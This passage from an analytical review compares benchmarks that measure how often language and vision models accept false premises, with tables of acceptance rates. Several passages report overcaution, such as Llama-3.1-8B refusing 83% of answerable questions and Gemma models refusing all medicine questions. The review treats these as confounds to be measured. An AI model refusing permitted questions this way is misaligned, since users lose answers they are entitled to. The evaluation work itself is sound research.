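| Baichuan2-13B | 90.2% | 58.6% | 33.1% | 25.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 89.2% | 58.8% | 36.6% | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 19.2% | 8.0% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4 | 64.9% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 11.4 |
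| ChatGLM3-6B | 64.6% | 43.9% | 16.4% | 27.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 58.3% | 25.8% | 4.8% | 21.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 56.5% | 23.0% | 4.1% | 18.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 56.3% | 19.4% | 1.1% | 18.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 40.4% | 27.8% | 14.3% | 13.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 19.1% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 11.2 |

Baichuan2-13B scored 0.902 on true premises and accepted more than half of the NSC premises. Llama2-13B accepted fewer NSC premises than any other model, including GPT-4, but scored only 0.191 on true premises. That low score suggests that Llama2-13B usually answered "no", rather than that it could spot errors as well as GPT-4.

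A fairer measure is how much more often a model answers "yes" to true premises than to false ones. The difference between true and NSC premises is about 32 points for Baichuan2-13B and about 7 for Llama2-13B. These figures are rough because each model was tested on false versions of only the facts it had confirmed, but the skipped questions can't change the order. Llama's difference would be at most 17 points even if they had all gone in its favour, and Baichuan's would be at least 27 even if they had all gone against it. Llama2-13B had the best record of rejecting NSC premises, but it was worse at telling true premises from false ones than Baichuan2-13B, which was one of the two models with the worst record.

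Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models consistently favour one answer to yes/no questions. They report that this tendency remained despite repeated questions and majority votes, and list it among the paper's limitations. Voting reduces random variation, but it could not have removed this tendency because it strengthens a consistent preference. If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, the majority of three tries will be "yes" 78% of the time.

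People show a similar tendency to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, which researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in human surveys. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current language models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Averaging a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" with its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no" can hide such a lean, so the paper uses the lower of the two as its baseline score. On the true and NSC premises in Art, that rule would move Llama2-13B from first to last among the ten models.

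Depending on how the task is worded, a model that tends to answer "yes" can also seem good at spotting false premises. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused KG-FPQ's yes/no questions about art but asked models whether each question contained a false premise, so "yes" meant rejecting the premise. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% of the false premises but also 80% of the true ones, so its score on false premises alone would overstate its ability to tell them apart. GPT-4o-mini flagged 44% of the false premises and 27% of the true ones. The percentages would fit a sample as small as 15 facts with six false versions each, so they are too uncertain to rank the two models. The paper also doesn't break them down by level.

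A larger test from August 2026, in Wang, Shwartz and Gonen's *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same thing. Models labelled 300 true and 300 false presuppositions built from Wikidata. Without any reference text, Llama-3-8B correctly labelled 96.0% of the false ones but only 22.7% of the true ones, while Gemini-3-Flash correctly labelled 92.3% and 74.0%. The Llama model looks slightly better if only false presuppositions are counted. Rejecting true presuppositions is a problem in ordinary use because only about 13% of real user questions contain a false one, an estimate Wang and colleagues base on a sample of 100.

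Response bias distorts comparisons between levels within one model much less. A model that ignored the content of the question would accept all six levels equally often, whatever its bias, so bias alone can't produce a difference between NSC and NNDC. Suppose instead that a model says "yes" whenever a claim seems likely enough, and that a yes-prone model has a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold would raise acceptance at every level but leave the levels in the same order. Baichuan2-13B and Llama2-13B both accepted NSC premises more often than NNDC premises, despite having opposite response biases.

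Bias can still change the size of the gap. When a model answers "no" to nearly everything, all its acceptance rates are close to zero, so they can't differ much. Llama2-13B's smaller gap (11.2 points, compared with 25.5 for Baichuan2-13B) therefore doesn't mean that plausibility affected it less.

### Does knowledge fail to protect models?

Zhu and colleagues compared subject areas and concluded that knowledge does not correlate positively with resistance to false premises. On average, models said "yes" to 70.8% of true premises about people, 61.4% about art and 58.6% about places, yet they were best at rejecting false premises about places.

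Response bias is another possible explanation. Averaged over the six levels, acceptance of false premises in yes/no questions was 22% for People, 20% for Art and 13% for Place. The order is the same for true premises, as it would be if models said "yes" more readily to questions about people than to questions about places. Baichuan2-7B, for example, said "yes" to 88% of true premises and 46% of false ones about people, but to only 60% and 24% about places. It may have known less about places and somehow been less prone to accept false premises about them, or it may just have said "yes" less often.

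The order changes in the open format, where there is no "yes" to favour. Models accepted 49% of false premises in Art, 41% in People and 37% in Place. They now do better on People than on Art, as expected if knowledge helps, but Place remains an exception. Place has the most distant NSC substitutes, which may have made its questions easier for a reason unrelated to knowledge.

The initial filter is a deeper problem because, to the extent that it works, it removes the facts a model doesn't know from every area. A model that knows 70% of the facts about people and 50% of those about places would be tested only on false premises about facts it knows, in both areas. We could then learn little from its score about whether knowledge helps, because there would be no unknown facts for comparison. These results therefore can't support the conclusion, though it could still be correct.

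### The effects of format and size

Zhu and colleagues also found that models did worse in the open format. The ten models tested in the yes/no format accepted an average of 18% of false premises across all levels and areas, while the eight tested in the open format accepted 42%. The two models missing from the open format, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, explain little of this gap, since leaving them out raises the yes/no average only to 20%. Seven of the eight models accepted more false premises in the open format in every area. The exception, Llama2-13B, accepted slightly fewer in People.

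The cause of the difference is less clear. Open questions hide the false claim, as in the Liverpool example, but the open figures also include vague answers and the judge's mistakes. The open results also don't show how often models reject true premises. KG-FPQ contains open questions with true premises, but Zhu and colleagues report scores only for the yes/no ones. Llama2-13B accepted 9% of false premises in Art's open format, while the next lowest rate was 34%, for Llama3-8B. Llama2-13B may have been good at spotting errors there, or it may have disputed true premises just as often.

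The claim that larger models accept false premises less often depends heavily on Llama2-13B. Zhu and colleagues put the models into three groups: five with 6 to 8 billion parameters, three with 13 to 14 billion, and the two GPT models, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. In the yes/no format, average acceptance falls from 22% to 18% to 10% across the groups, but without Llama2-13B the middle group's average rises to 25%, which is higher than the small models' average. The same reversal appears in the open format, where the small models average 46% and the middle group averages 36% with Llama2-13B and 51% without it. Size therefore gives no dependable advantage among these open-weight models. The GPT models did better in the yes/no format, but they differed from the others in much more than size, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test them in the open format.

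## What other ways are there to grade a false premise?

KG-FPQ grades false premises only by closeness in a knowledge graph. Other researchers have varied how well a false claim fits its surroundings, how far it is from the truth, what kind of error it contains and how much work it takes to check. Most weren't trying to grade plausibility, so a higher grade on their scales doesn't always mean a more believable premise.

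### How well the claim fits its surroundings

A model that expects knives beside forks may report a knife in a photograph of a table laid with only plates and forks. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces POPE, a benchmark that tests for this kind of mistake. It has six yes/no questions for each of 500 labelled photographs, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" Three of the six are about objects in the photograph, and three are about absent ones.

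POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. In the random version, they can be anything on the collection's list of objects. The popular version uses the objects that appear most often across the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that appear most often alongside the things in the photograph. For the table photograph, a giraffe might come up in the random version, and a knife would be likely in the adversarial one.

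The published scores for one model, InstructBLIP, imply that it accepted 18% of random absent objects, 30% of popular ones and 51% of adversarial ones. It said "yes" to 95% of questions about objects that were present in all three versions of the test, so a change in its general tendency to say "yes" can't explain the rise. Another model, LLaVA, said "yes" to almost everything, so its acceptance rate could differ little between versions.

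POPE measures whether a claim describes an ordinary scene, a source of plausibility that KG-FPQ mostly leaves out. But the absent objects also differ in other ways. For example, a knife is smaller than a giraffe and easier to overlook, so a model might be less sure that it's absent. The people who labelled the photographs could also have overlooked a knife, in which case "yes" would be correct but count as an error. As with close substitutes in KG-FPQ, this risk is probably greatest for the most plausible items.

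### How far the claim is from the truth

Numerical errors are easy to grade by size. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a passage containing the answer, and then changed the answer in the passage. They multiplied numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10, so a maximum dose of 30 mg could become 36 mg or 300 mg. For names and places, a language model wrote slight, significant and comical alterations.

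Overall, the six models tested gave up their own correct answer for the false one in the passage more than 60% of the time. They did so less often the further the false figure was from the true one. This is some of the clearest evidence of a graded effect, because the question and the rest of the passage stay the same while the error grows.

However, the false claim in ClashEval is in the passage, not in the question. A model that answers from a supplied document is usually doing what the user wants, and the document may be more recent than the model's training data. A question about Lennon's death in Liverpool gives the model no such reason to defer. Errors on the two tasks may share a cause, but ClashEval's adoption rate doesn't measure how often models accept false premises.

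Distance from the true value is also an imperfect measure of plausibility, because the same multiplier can produce an absurd claim about one fact and a believable claim about another. Halving the winning time in an Olympic 100 metres gives about five seconds, which no human could run, but most people would see nothing odd in half the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Comparisons within a single fact avoid this problem, but averages at each multiplier mix absurd claims with believable ones.

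### How severe the flaw is

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) also uses supplied text, but it tests whether a model declines to answer when it should. It starts with questions that models can answer from the text, then introduces a flaw using one of 176 written strategies. The strategies cover six kinds of flaw, including false premises. In the paper's example, a user asks why a company's Mars division failed, although the text says the company has no Mars division.

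Each flaw has one of three intensities. A low-intensity flaw is mild enough that a competent model should still answer correctly. The model should refuse to answer when the flaw is medium or high intensity. High-intensity flaws are more severe and are often logical paradoxes. Four language models wrote the altered questions, and all four had to approve an item before it entered the benchmark. One version of the benchmark has one passage per question, and another has ten.

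Answering a low-intensity question is correct, so it doesn't count here as accepting a false premise. The low level therefore doesn't represent the most confusable false premises, even though its flaws are the subtlest. Muhamed and colleagues report that refusals rose by an average of 47 percentage points between low and medium intensity. A perfect model would show a rise of 100 points, because the correct response changes from answering to refusing between those levels.

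Only the step from medium to high intensity compares questions that should all be refused. GPT-4o's refusals rose by one point between those levels in the ten-passage version. The paper's results by intensity combine all six kinds of flaw, so they don't show how models responded to false premises at each level.

The paper also reports accuracy on false premises alone, but this too is a poor guide to whether models accept them. Models had to refuse by giving a code for the reason, and a refusal with the wrong code counted as incorrect. The table gives averages for nine leading models from mid-2025, with medium and high intensity combined.

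| Response to a false premise | One passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused because of a false premise | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| Refused because information was missing | 40.2% | 23.4% |
| Refused for another reason | 2.2% | 11.3% |
| Answered the question | 4.3% | 11.9% |

Error rates can overstate how often models accept false premises. Models got 47% of the false-premise questions wrong in both versions, but they answered only 4% of the questions in one and 12% in the other. Most of the remaining errors were refusals for the wrong reason, such as saying that the text doesn't mention a Mars division, which neither corrects the user's mistake nor accepts it.

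Even these low rates may overstate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the instructions listed false premises among the reasons for refusing and the text supplied the evidence against the premise. A user who asks about Lennon's death in Liverpool gives the model no such instructions or evidence.

### What kind of error it is, and what it takes to catch it

Benchmarks can also sort premises by type of mistake. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) did this when it introduced FalseQA, a dataset of 2,365 human-written questions, each with an explanation of the error and a corrected version. One example is "How many eyes does the sun have?", which gives the sun a property it lacks. These error types help describe a model's weaknesses, but they have no natural order, and a single type can include both absurd premises, such as the sun having eyes, and believable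 ones, such as a wrong boiling point.

Li and colleagues organised the image benchmark JBA by the ability needed to spot an error, and they put its three main types in order. The perceptual level covers things directly visible in the image, such as colours and numbers of objects. The cognitive level covers relationships and context, including where things are and what mood someone seems to be in. The reasoning level covers logic and common knowledge.

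Language models alone built the questions. One looked for a fact of the required type in a photograph and wrote a short caption that included it. Another replaced the fact with a false one and wrote a question that assumed the false fact while asking about something else. It also wrote a question containing the true fact as a control, although the two questions can also differ in wording.

Li and colleagues report overall accuracy and two measures of precision (how often a model is right when it calls a premise false, and how often it is right when it calls one true). If the benchmark has equal numbers of true and false premises, overall accuracy and the first precision measure are enough to calculate acceptance rates. The second measure is a check on this assumption, and it agrees with the calculated rates to within half a point in all twelve cases below.

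| Model | Perceptual | Cognitive | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32% | 45% | 20% |
| InternVL3-8B | 41% | 55% | 31% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 61% | 45% | 21% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 76% | 70% | 41% |

All four models accepted the fewest false premises at the reasoning level, supposedly the hardest. The most likely explanation is that the levels don't control for plausibility. If a question describes a red car as blue, nothing in the wording seems odd, and only the photograph shows the mistake. But a model may be able to recognize a false piece of common knowledge without the photograph. The paper doesn't report asking the same questions without the images, which would test this explanation.

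The number of steps needed to check a premise distinguishes the questions in *MultiHoax*. This number can vary independently of how believable the premise is, as these four questions show.

| | One fact to check | Two facts to connect |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die? | How old was John Lennon when he died in the city of his birth? |
| Absurd | Where in the *Mona Lisa* did John Lennon die? | How old was John Lennon when he died in Leonardo da Vinci's most famous painting? |

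A model needs both facts to reject the believable question on the right, but it can skip the extra step in the absurd one beneath it, because nobody can die in a painting, whichever one the user means. So extra steps may matter much more for believable premises than for absurd ones. Testing that would require all four kinds of question about the same facts. A benchmark with only multi-step questions can't separate the effect of plausibility from the effect of extra steps.

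### Whether the thing exists at all

All the methods so far alter or contradict something about a real subject. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead asks models about things that don't exist. One part of the benchmark invents animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing or swapping words from real names. A program checks that each new name isn't already in a database. This part has 8,000 questions, 2,000 for each category.

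The other part has 1,950 questions about invented businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Two language models propose names, a third combines them, and a web search screens out any that already exist. Bang and colleagues used three models because the results depended on which one invented the names. For instance, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were both worse at rejecting names from Llama-3.1-405B than names from the other models.

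A judge model labeled whether each response treated the thing as real, and its labels matched human judgments on about 95% of a sample of 440 responses. All 13 models tested accepted more of the recombined names than of the invented businesses, events and products. The table gives results for five of them, along with the share of ordinary, answerable questions each refused in a separate part of the benchmark.

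| Model | Refused answerable questions | Accepted recombined names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 63.6% | 69.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.1% | 90.9% | 76.1% |

The first column matters because neither set of invented names has matching questions about real ones. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the questions it should have been able to answer, so its apparent skill at spotting invented names may partly reflect general caution. But caution doesn't fully explain the results, since Claude-3-haiku refused more answerable questions than Llama-3.1-405B but accepted six times as many recombined names.

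Acceptance also varied by subject. Two Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented. The other 11 models accepted an average of 34% of invented medicines, 50% of invented animals, 70% of invented plants and 76% of invented bacteria. Factors other than plausibility could explain these differences. Models may have learned to be especially careful about medicines, and they probably know less about bacteria than about animals. Some of the invented species may also be real, since the database can omit real species.

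Bang and colleagues come closest to an ordered grade when they compare places. They sorted cities and countries into three groups by how often the names appear in digitised books, then invented businesses and events in each. According to the paper's main text, models accepted these inventions least often for moderately well-known places, but according to the appendix, they accepted them most often there. The appendix is probably right, because it fits the explanation offered in both. A model may detect that it has no information about an obscure town, and it may have enough information about a famous city to detect that a business is unfamiliar. For places in between, it can't distinguish a business that doesn't exist from one it fails to recall.

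If that account is correct, acceptance rises and then falls as places become better known. Plausibility would not easily explain this pattern, because an invented café is about as believable in a small town as in Paris. The fame of the place seems to measure how well a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. The paper shows the results by group only in a chart, so the size of the difference is unclear.

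### How many people believe it

Some falsehoods are plausible because people keep repeating them. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) introduced EchoMist, a benchmark of questions that assume false claims already in circulation, collected from sources such as fact-checking sites. The question in the title, for example, assumes that people need protection from the radiation of 5G phone networks. The 15 models in the study often answered such questions without correcting the assumption.

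A false premise about 5G radiation is closer to ordinary use than the claim that Lennon died in the *Mona Lisa*, since people do ask about 5G radiation. But EchoMist doesn't grade its claims by how many people believe them, and it has no matching set of falsehoods that few people believe. A high acceptance rate therefore can't show that popularity made the claims harder to reject. They could be hard to reject because they concern recent events or technical subjects.

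Popularity may also help a model reject a claim. A widespread falsehood attracts corrections, and a model's training data can include both. Bang and colleagues describe an extreme case in TruthfulQA, an older set of 817 questions mostly about common misconceptions. They say models now do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them, partly because the questions have entered the training data. A fair test of popularity's effect would need to measure how often people repeat a claim and how often they correct it.

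### Asking people or models to rate plausibility

The most direct way to grade a false premise would be to show it to people who don't know the answer, have them rate how likely it seems, and average the ratings. Unlike a position in a graph, this grade would apply equally well to Lennon's death, an invented café and a claim about 5G. None of the benchmarks described above grades its premises this way.

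Using a language model as the rater would be cheaper but riskier. The rater may share training data with the models being tested, so the same claims may mislead it for the same reasons. Models also disagree about how to judge such material. In the one-passage version of RefusalBench, four models checked the altered questions against several criteria, including whether each flaw had the intended intensity. Their agreement on whether an item passed averaged only 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure covers all the criteria together, but it gives little reason to trust a single model's ratings.

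### Why counting fooled models is circular

A benchmark could grade each premise by how many models accept it, instead of by a definition. For example, researchers could run ten models and call a premise highly confusable if at least seven accept it and barely confusable if no more than three do. These grades sort questions by difficulty, which helps in choosing a short, demanding test. They can't show that plausibility causes acceptance, because acceptance defines them.

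Sorting premises by how many models accept them can produce a large gap in acceptance rates by chance alone. Suppose all the premises are equally plausible and each of the ten models accepts any premise with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. Seven or more models will accept some of the premises by luck. The average acceptance rate will be about 74% for those premises and about 26% for premises that three or fewer models accept, and this 48-point gap comes entirely from the sorting.

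Testing an eleventh model would remove this illusion, since in this example it would accept half the premises in both groups. A real eleventh model would probably accept more of the premises graded highly confusable, but we still wouldn't know why. If the benchmark labeled some true premises as false, as with Hitchcock's appearance in *Psycho*, knowledgeable models would accept them, the grading would rank them as highly confusable, and a new model would accept them too. The same would happen with premises about obscure subjects that none of the models had learned about. In both cases the grade would predict acceptance well without measuring plausibility.

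A milder version of the problem arises when researchers use models to choose which questions to keep. The 8,770 questions in HaluEval 2.0, which cover areas such as medicine and finance, were selected because models were most likely to make things up when answering them. Bang and colleagues point out that this may exaggerate how often models make things up in real use.

RefusalBench could have the opposite bias, because the four models that approved its questions are also among the nine it tested. A question was less likely to be kept if one of those four missed its flaw. On false premises, the four averaged 60% accuracy in the one-passage version, compared with 48% for the other five, but in the ten-passage version the averages were 54% and 53%. So there is no consistent sign that the selection helped them.

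KG-FPQ avoids this circularity because Zhu and colleagues set its levels from the graph before any model answered a question. POPE's counts of objects and ClashEval's multipliers avoid it in the same way. When grades are fixed in advance, acceptance could be unrelated to them, so finding a relationship is informative.

### The methods compared

A matched control in the table below is a version of the same item that omits the false claim or changes only the graded property.

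| Method | What is varied | Matched control? | Are the grades ordered? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph edits (KG-FPQ) | The substitute's links to the subject and similarity to the true object | Yes, the question with the true object | Partly | Some edits may be true |
| Co-occurrence (POPE) | How common the absent object is, or how often it appears with the objects shown | Partly, questions about other objects in the same image | Yes | The object's size and visibility change too |
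| Intensity (RefusalBench) | Severity of the flaw | Yes, the original answerable question | Yes, but the lowest grade should be answered | No results by intensity for false premises alone |
| Error type (FalseQA) | What the premise gets wrong | Yes, a corrected question | No | Each type mixes believable and absurd claims |
| Ability required (JBA) | The skill needed to spot the error | Yes, but the wording can differ | Yes, by ability | Plausibility is uncontrolled |
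| Checking steps (*MultiHoax*) | The number of facts to connect | Possible, by stating the same premise directly | Yes, by number of steps | Measures work, not believability |
| Invented names (HalluLens) | Subject, source of the name and fame of the place | No | Only for fame of the place | General caution can look like detection |
| Numerical distance (ClashEval) | Size of the error | Yes, the passage with the true figure | Yes | The false claim is in the text, not the question |
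| Popular belief (EchoMist) | Nothing, since all the claims are in circulation | No matching unpopular claims | No | Can't isolate the effect of popularity |
| Ratings by people | Judged likelihood | Possible | Yes | Depends on what the raters know |
| Number of models fooled | Difficulty for models | Possible | Yes | Circular as evidence about plausibility |

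## Does plausibility matter when the rest of the question stays the same?

GPT-4o accepted about 10% of the false premises about party conferences that Sieker and colleagues wrote. The same three researchers also tested it on false premises about party policies, and it accepted 41.4% of those. In this companion study, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked, for example, whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a far-right German party, doesn't favour permanent border controls. (It does favour them.)

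Models differed in whether they more often accepted false premises about a policy or about a politician attending a rival party's conference. The two smaller models accepted more of the conference premises. Llama-3-8B accepted 50.0% of them and 31.3% of the policy premises, and Mistral-7B accepted 91.5% and 64.1%. The two sets of questions differ in subject, wording and how likely a model is to know the facts, so neither result is much evidence about the effect of plausibility.

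### Why matched pairs are stronger evidence

A matched pair consists of two questions that differ only in the property under study. For example, one question might have a politician giving a speech at a conference and the other might have the same politician singing karaoke there, with the party and the rest of the sentence unchanged. A model that knows nothing about the conference knows equally little in both cases, so if it accepts the speech but rejects the karaoke, ignorance can't explain the difference.

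Matching also makes chance a less likely explanation. Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs and rejects both versions in 60 and accepts both in 20. In the remaining 20 pairs, it accepts only the believable version 18 times and only the unlikely one twice. If plausibility made no difference, the model would be equally likely to accept either version in each of those 20 pairs, and a split this lopsided in favour of the believable version would happen about once in 5,000 tries. Overall, the model accepts 38% of the believable versions and 22% of the unlikely ones. If the same two rates came from 200 unrelated questions, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 150 tries.

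KG-FPQ already has a matched design, but its substitutions sometimes make a premise true by accident or introduce small grammatical errors. Both problems may be more common at some confusability levels than at others. Two later experiments changed plausibility in other ways, so they are unlikely to have the same problems.

### A speech or karaoke at the wrong conference

Sieker and colleagues released their experiment and the policy study together as the FLEX benchmark. Half of the 1,104 conference prompts describe a likely activity, such as giving a speech, and half an unlikely one, such as singing karaoke. As long as the politician wasn't at the conference, the premise is false whichever activity the prompt describes.

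The prompts also differ in the word that introduces the presupposition and the kind of sentence around it. Both affected how often models accepted the premise, though not equally in every model. These features are the same within each pair, so they can't explain the differences in the table below.

| Model | Likely activity accepted | Unlikely activity accepted | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
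|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.13% | 1.87% | 16.3 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.50% | 42.62% | 14.9 | 1.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The 95% margin of error is about 3 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama, counting each prompt once because three runs of the same prompt are not independent. The real margins are probably somewhat wider, since the prompts reuse the same parties and activities.

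GPT-4o and Llama look equally sensitive to plausibility if we compare percentage points, but GPT-4o looks far more sensitive if we compare odds. The odds are the number of premises accepted for each one not accepted, and the odds ratio divides the odds for likely activities by the odds for unlikely ones. GPT-4o was almost ten times as likely to accept the premise about the speech as the one about the karaoke, while Llama was only about a third more likely to.

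The measures disagree because an acceptance rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, which leaves little room for a gap near either end (floor and ceiling effects). GPT-4o accepted about 10% of premises overall, so its gap could have been 20 points at most. Llama accepted about half, so its gap could have been as large as 100 points, but it was 15. Mistral accepted 91.51%, so its gap could not have exceeded 17 points even if it had accepted every likely scenario. A small gap for Mistral would therefore be poor evidence that plausibility doesn't affect it.

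Llama's lower acceptance of unlikely activities doesn't necessarily mean that it corrected more users. About a third of its responses were imprecise, so some of the difference could consist of vague answers. (The paper's text puts Llama's rejection rate at 50.05%, but the three shares in its table add up to 100% only with 15.55%.)

The karaoke detail may have made the claim less believable to GPT-4o, as the experiment intended, or its oddness may have drawn attention to a claim that GPT-4o would otherwise have let pass. In the second case, GPT-4o might also reject true claims about karaoke at conferences. Questions about strange things that politicians really did would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that checks the facts should accept their premises, while a model that rejects odd claims should not.

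### Political distance

A politician's appearance at another party's conference should also seem less likely the further apart the two parties are. Sieker and colleagues found that political orientation affected acceptance, but distance alone doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-4o accepted the fewest premises when the premise paired the AfD with either Die Linke or the CDU. Die Linke is at the other end of the political spectrum from the AfD, but the CDU is a centre-right party, on the same side as the AfD.

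Lachenmaier and colleagues point out that the AfD and the CDU have less in common than Die Linke and the centre-left SPD, so political distance between the parties may still be part of the explanation. Their results suggest that GPT-4o also treats the AfD differently from other parties. It rejected false claims about AfD policy more readily than false claims about other parties' policies, even when it did poorly on direct questions about the same AfD policies. It rejected the premise in all three runs for a quarter of the AfD questions where it had shown weak knowledge.

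GPT-4o may have learned to be careful about a controversial party, or it may have learned that other parties avoid appearing with the AfD, which would make the premise implausible for a reason unrelated to policy. Changing the party also changes much more of the question than changing the activity does, so the speech and karaoke pairs are better evidence.

### Asking where an absent object is

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison with photographs. POPE had shown that models often say "yes" when asked whether a plausible but absent object is in a picture. PVFH-Bench also includes questions that take the absent object for granted, such as whether the magazine is mainly in the upper or lower half of a picture that contains no magazine.

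The benchmark uses 258 photographs. For each one, the model Qwen3.5-Plus chose a clearly visible object and named a similar-looking kind of object that isn't there, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. A model also named an absent object that didn't have to resemble anything in the picture, such as a television for the newspaper picture.

Wang, Cui and colleagues then asked four questions about each photograph. Two of the questions use the same sentence about location or size, one with the look-alike and the other with the unrelated object. The table shows the average accuracy of ten models with reasoning switched off.

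| Object in the question | Plain question: "Is it in the image?" | Presupposing question: "Is it in the upper or the lower half?" |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper (present) | 97.2% | Not asked |
| Magazine (absent, looks like the newspaper) | 76.0% | 45.2% |
| Television (absent, unrelated) | Not asked | 71.9% |

In the presupposing questions, replacing the unrelated object with the look-alike raised acceptance of the false premise from 28% to 55%. Acceptance rose in all ten models, by 14 to 40 points.

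The paper reports a slightly larger drop, from 72.76% to 43.51%. Its averages count five models twice, with and without reasoning, while the table above counts each of the ten models once. When a second judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the same ten models' responses, the average fell 28 points, from 70.4% to 42.4%. The drop therefore doesn't depend on the choice of judge, although some individual scores do. Seed-2.0-Lite scored 68.6% on look-alikes with the original judge and 54.3% with the second. It often said that the object was absent and then gave the position of something else, and the judges disagreed about whether that counted as a rejection.

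Wrong labels can't explain much of the gap either. A person checked the photographs for 114 of the supposedly absent objects and found only one. Zhu and colleagues report no such check for KG-FPQ.

### What the missing questions leave unseparated

A look-alike can cause errors in two ways. The model may mistake the newspaper for a magazine, or it may see that there is no magazine and still answer as if there were one. The plain question measures the first kind of error, which models made 24% of the time.

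The 27-point drop shows that resemblance matters when the question presupposes the object. But Wang, Cui and colleagues didn't ask the plain question about unrelated objects, so we can't calculate how much harder a look-alike makes that question. We therefore can't tell whether the presupposition increases the effect of resemblance.

The missing figure appears in another benchmark. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked plain questions about both random and plausible absent objects. They chose the plausible objects by how strongly each is associated with the objects in the photograph. In a picture of a baseball game, for example, the plausible absent object was a baseball cap and the random one was a statue. Another question presupposed the plausible object by asking what logo was on the batter's cap.

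On the half of the benchmark that takes its objects from human labels, five models averaged the following acceptance rates:

- Random object, plain question: 7%
- Plausible object, plain question: 30%
- Plausible object, presupposing question: 60%

Khayatan and colleagues left out the presupposing question about a random object, so their benchmark has no result to compare with PVFH-Bench's. The two benchmarks' results can't safely be combined, because they come from different models and the false premises are plausible for different reasons. A cap is plausible because it belongs in the scene, and a magazine is plausible because it looks like a newspaper.

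Even a borrowed figure would not show whether the presupposition strengthens the effect of resemblance. If the models in PVFH-Bench had also accepted 7% of unrelated objects in the plain question, resemblance would add 17 percentage points in the plain question and 27 in the presupposing one, so the presupposition would seem to strengthen the effect. But the odds ratios would be about 4 and 3, so it would seem to weaken it. As with GPT-4o and Llama, the answer depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds ratios, because one of the rates is so close to zero.

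### Misnamed objects and obvious absences

When the object in a question resembles one in the picture, the premise is more plausible, but the user may also have used the wrong word. If a user asks where the magazine is and the picture shows a newspaper, a person might helpfully guess that the user means the newspaper and answer "in the lower half". No such guess is possible if the user asks about "the television", because nothing in the picture could be what they mean.

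One of the published reasoning traces (the notes a model writes before its answer) shows this kind of guessing. The question asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that there was no license plate, considered which of two nearby signs the user might have mistaken for one, and answered "right". The grading rules count this as accepting the premise, which is reasonable because the user never learns about the mistake. But the model made the error when it guessed what the user probably meant, after it had correctly noted that the picture had no license plate.

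This explanation works less well for the baseball cap. Khayatan and colleagues picked objects that fit the scene, and the picture often contains nothing similar that the user could have misnamed. The models they tested still accepted 60% of the questions that presupposed these objects, so misnaming is probably only part of the explanation.

A model chose the unrelated objects in PVFH-Bench by naming something absent from each picture. It named only 36 kinds of object for 258 photographs, and it may have favoured things that are obviously out of place. If so, the 27-point difference compares look-alikes with obviously out-of-place objects, and results for ordinary absent objects might fall somewhere in between.

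Finally, the benchmark has no true-premise version that asks where the newspaper was, so it can't identify a model that refuses every question about location. But refusing every such question can't have created the gap between look-alikes and unrelated objects.

### The effect of reasoning in PVFH-Bench

Wang, Cui and colleagues retested five of the models with reasoning switched on. Average accuracy on presupposing questions about look-alikes fell from 60.93% to 40.16%. The table gives the acceptance rates for these five models.

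| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about the look-alike | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Presupposing question about the unrelated object | 15.3% | 25.6% |
| Presupposing question about the look-alike | 39.1% | 59.8% |

Reasoning made the models slightly better at saying whether the look-alike was there, so it doesn't seem to have harmed their recognition of objects. But it lowered their performance on questions that assumed the object was there, by 21 points for look-alikes and 10 points for unrelated objects.

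All five models did worse on look-alikes with reasoning, though by very different amounts. Qwen3.5-Plus went from accepting 25% of them to 63%, while Qwen3-VL-32B went from 42% to 56%. Qwen3-VL-8B got worse at rejecting look-alikes even though it got better at rejecting unrelated objects. The two Qwen3-VL comparisons use separately trained versions of each model, so reasoning may not be the only cause of those changes. The two Seed models have adjustable reasoning levels, and neither became consistently more accurate as the level increased.

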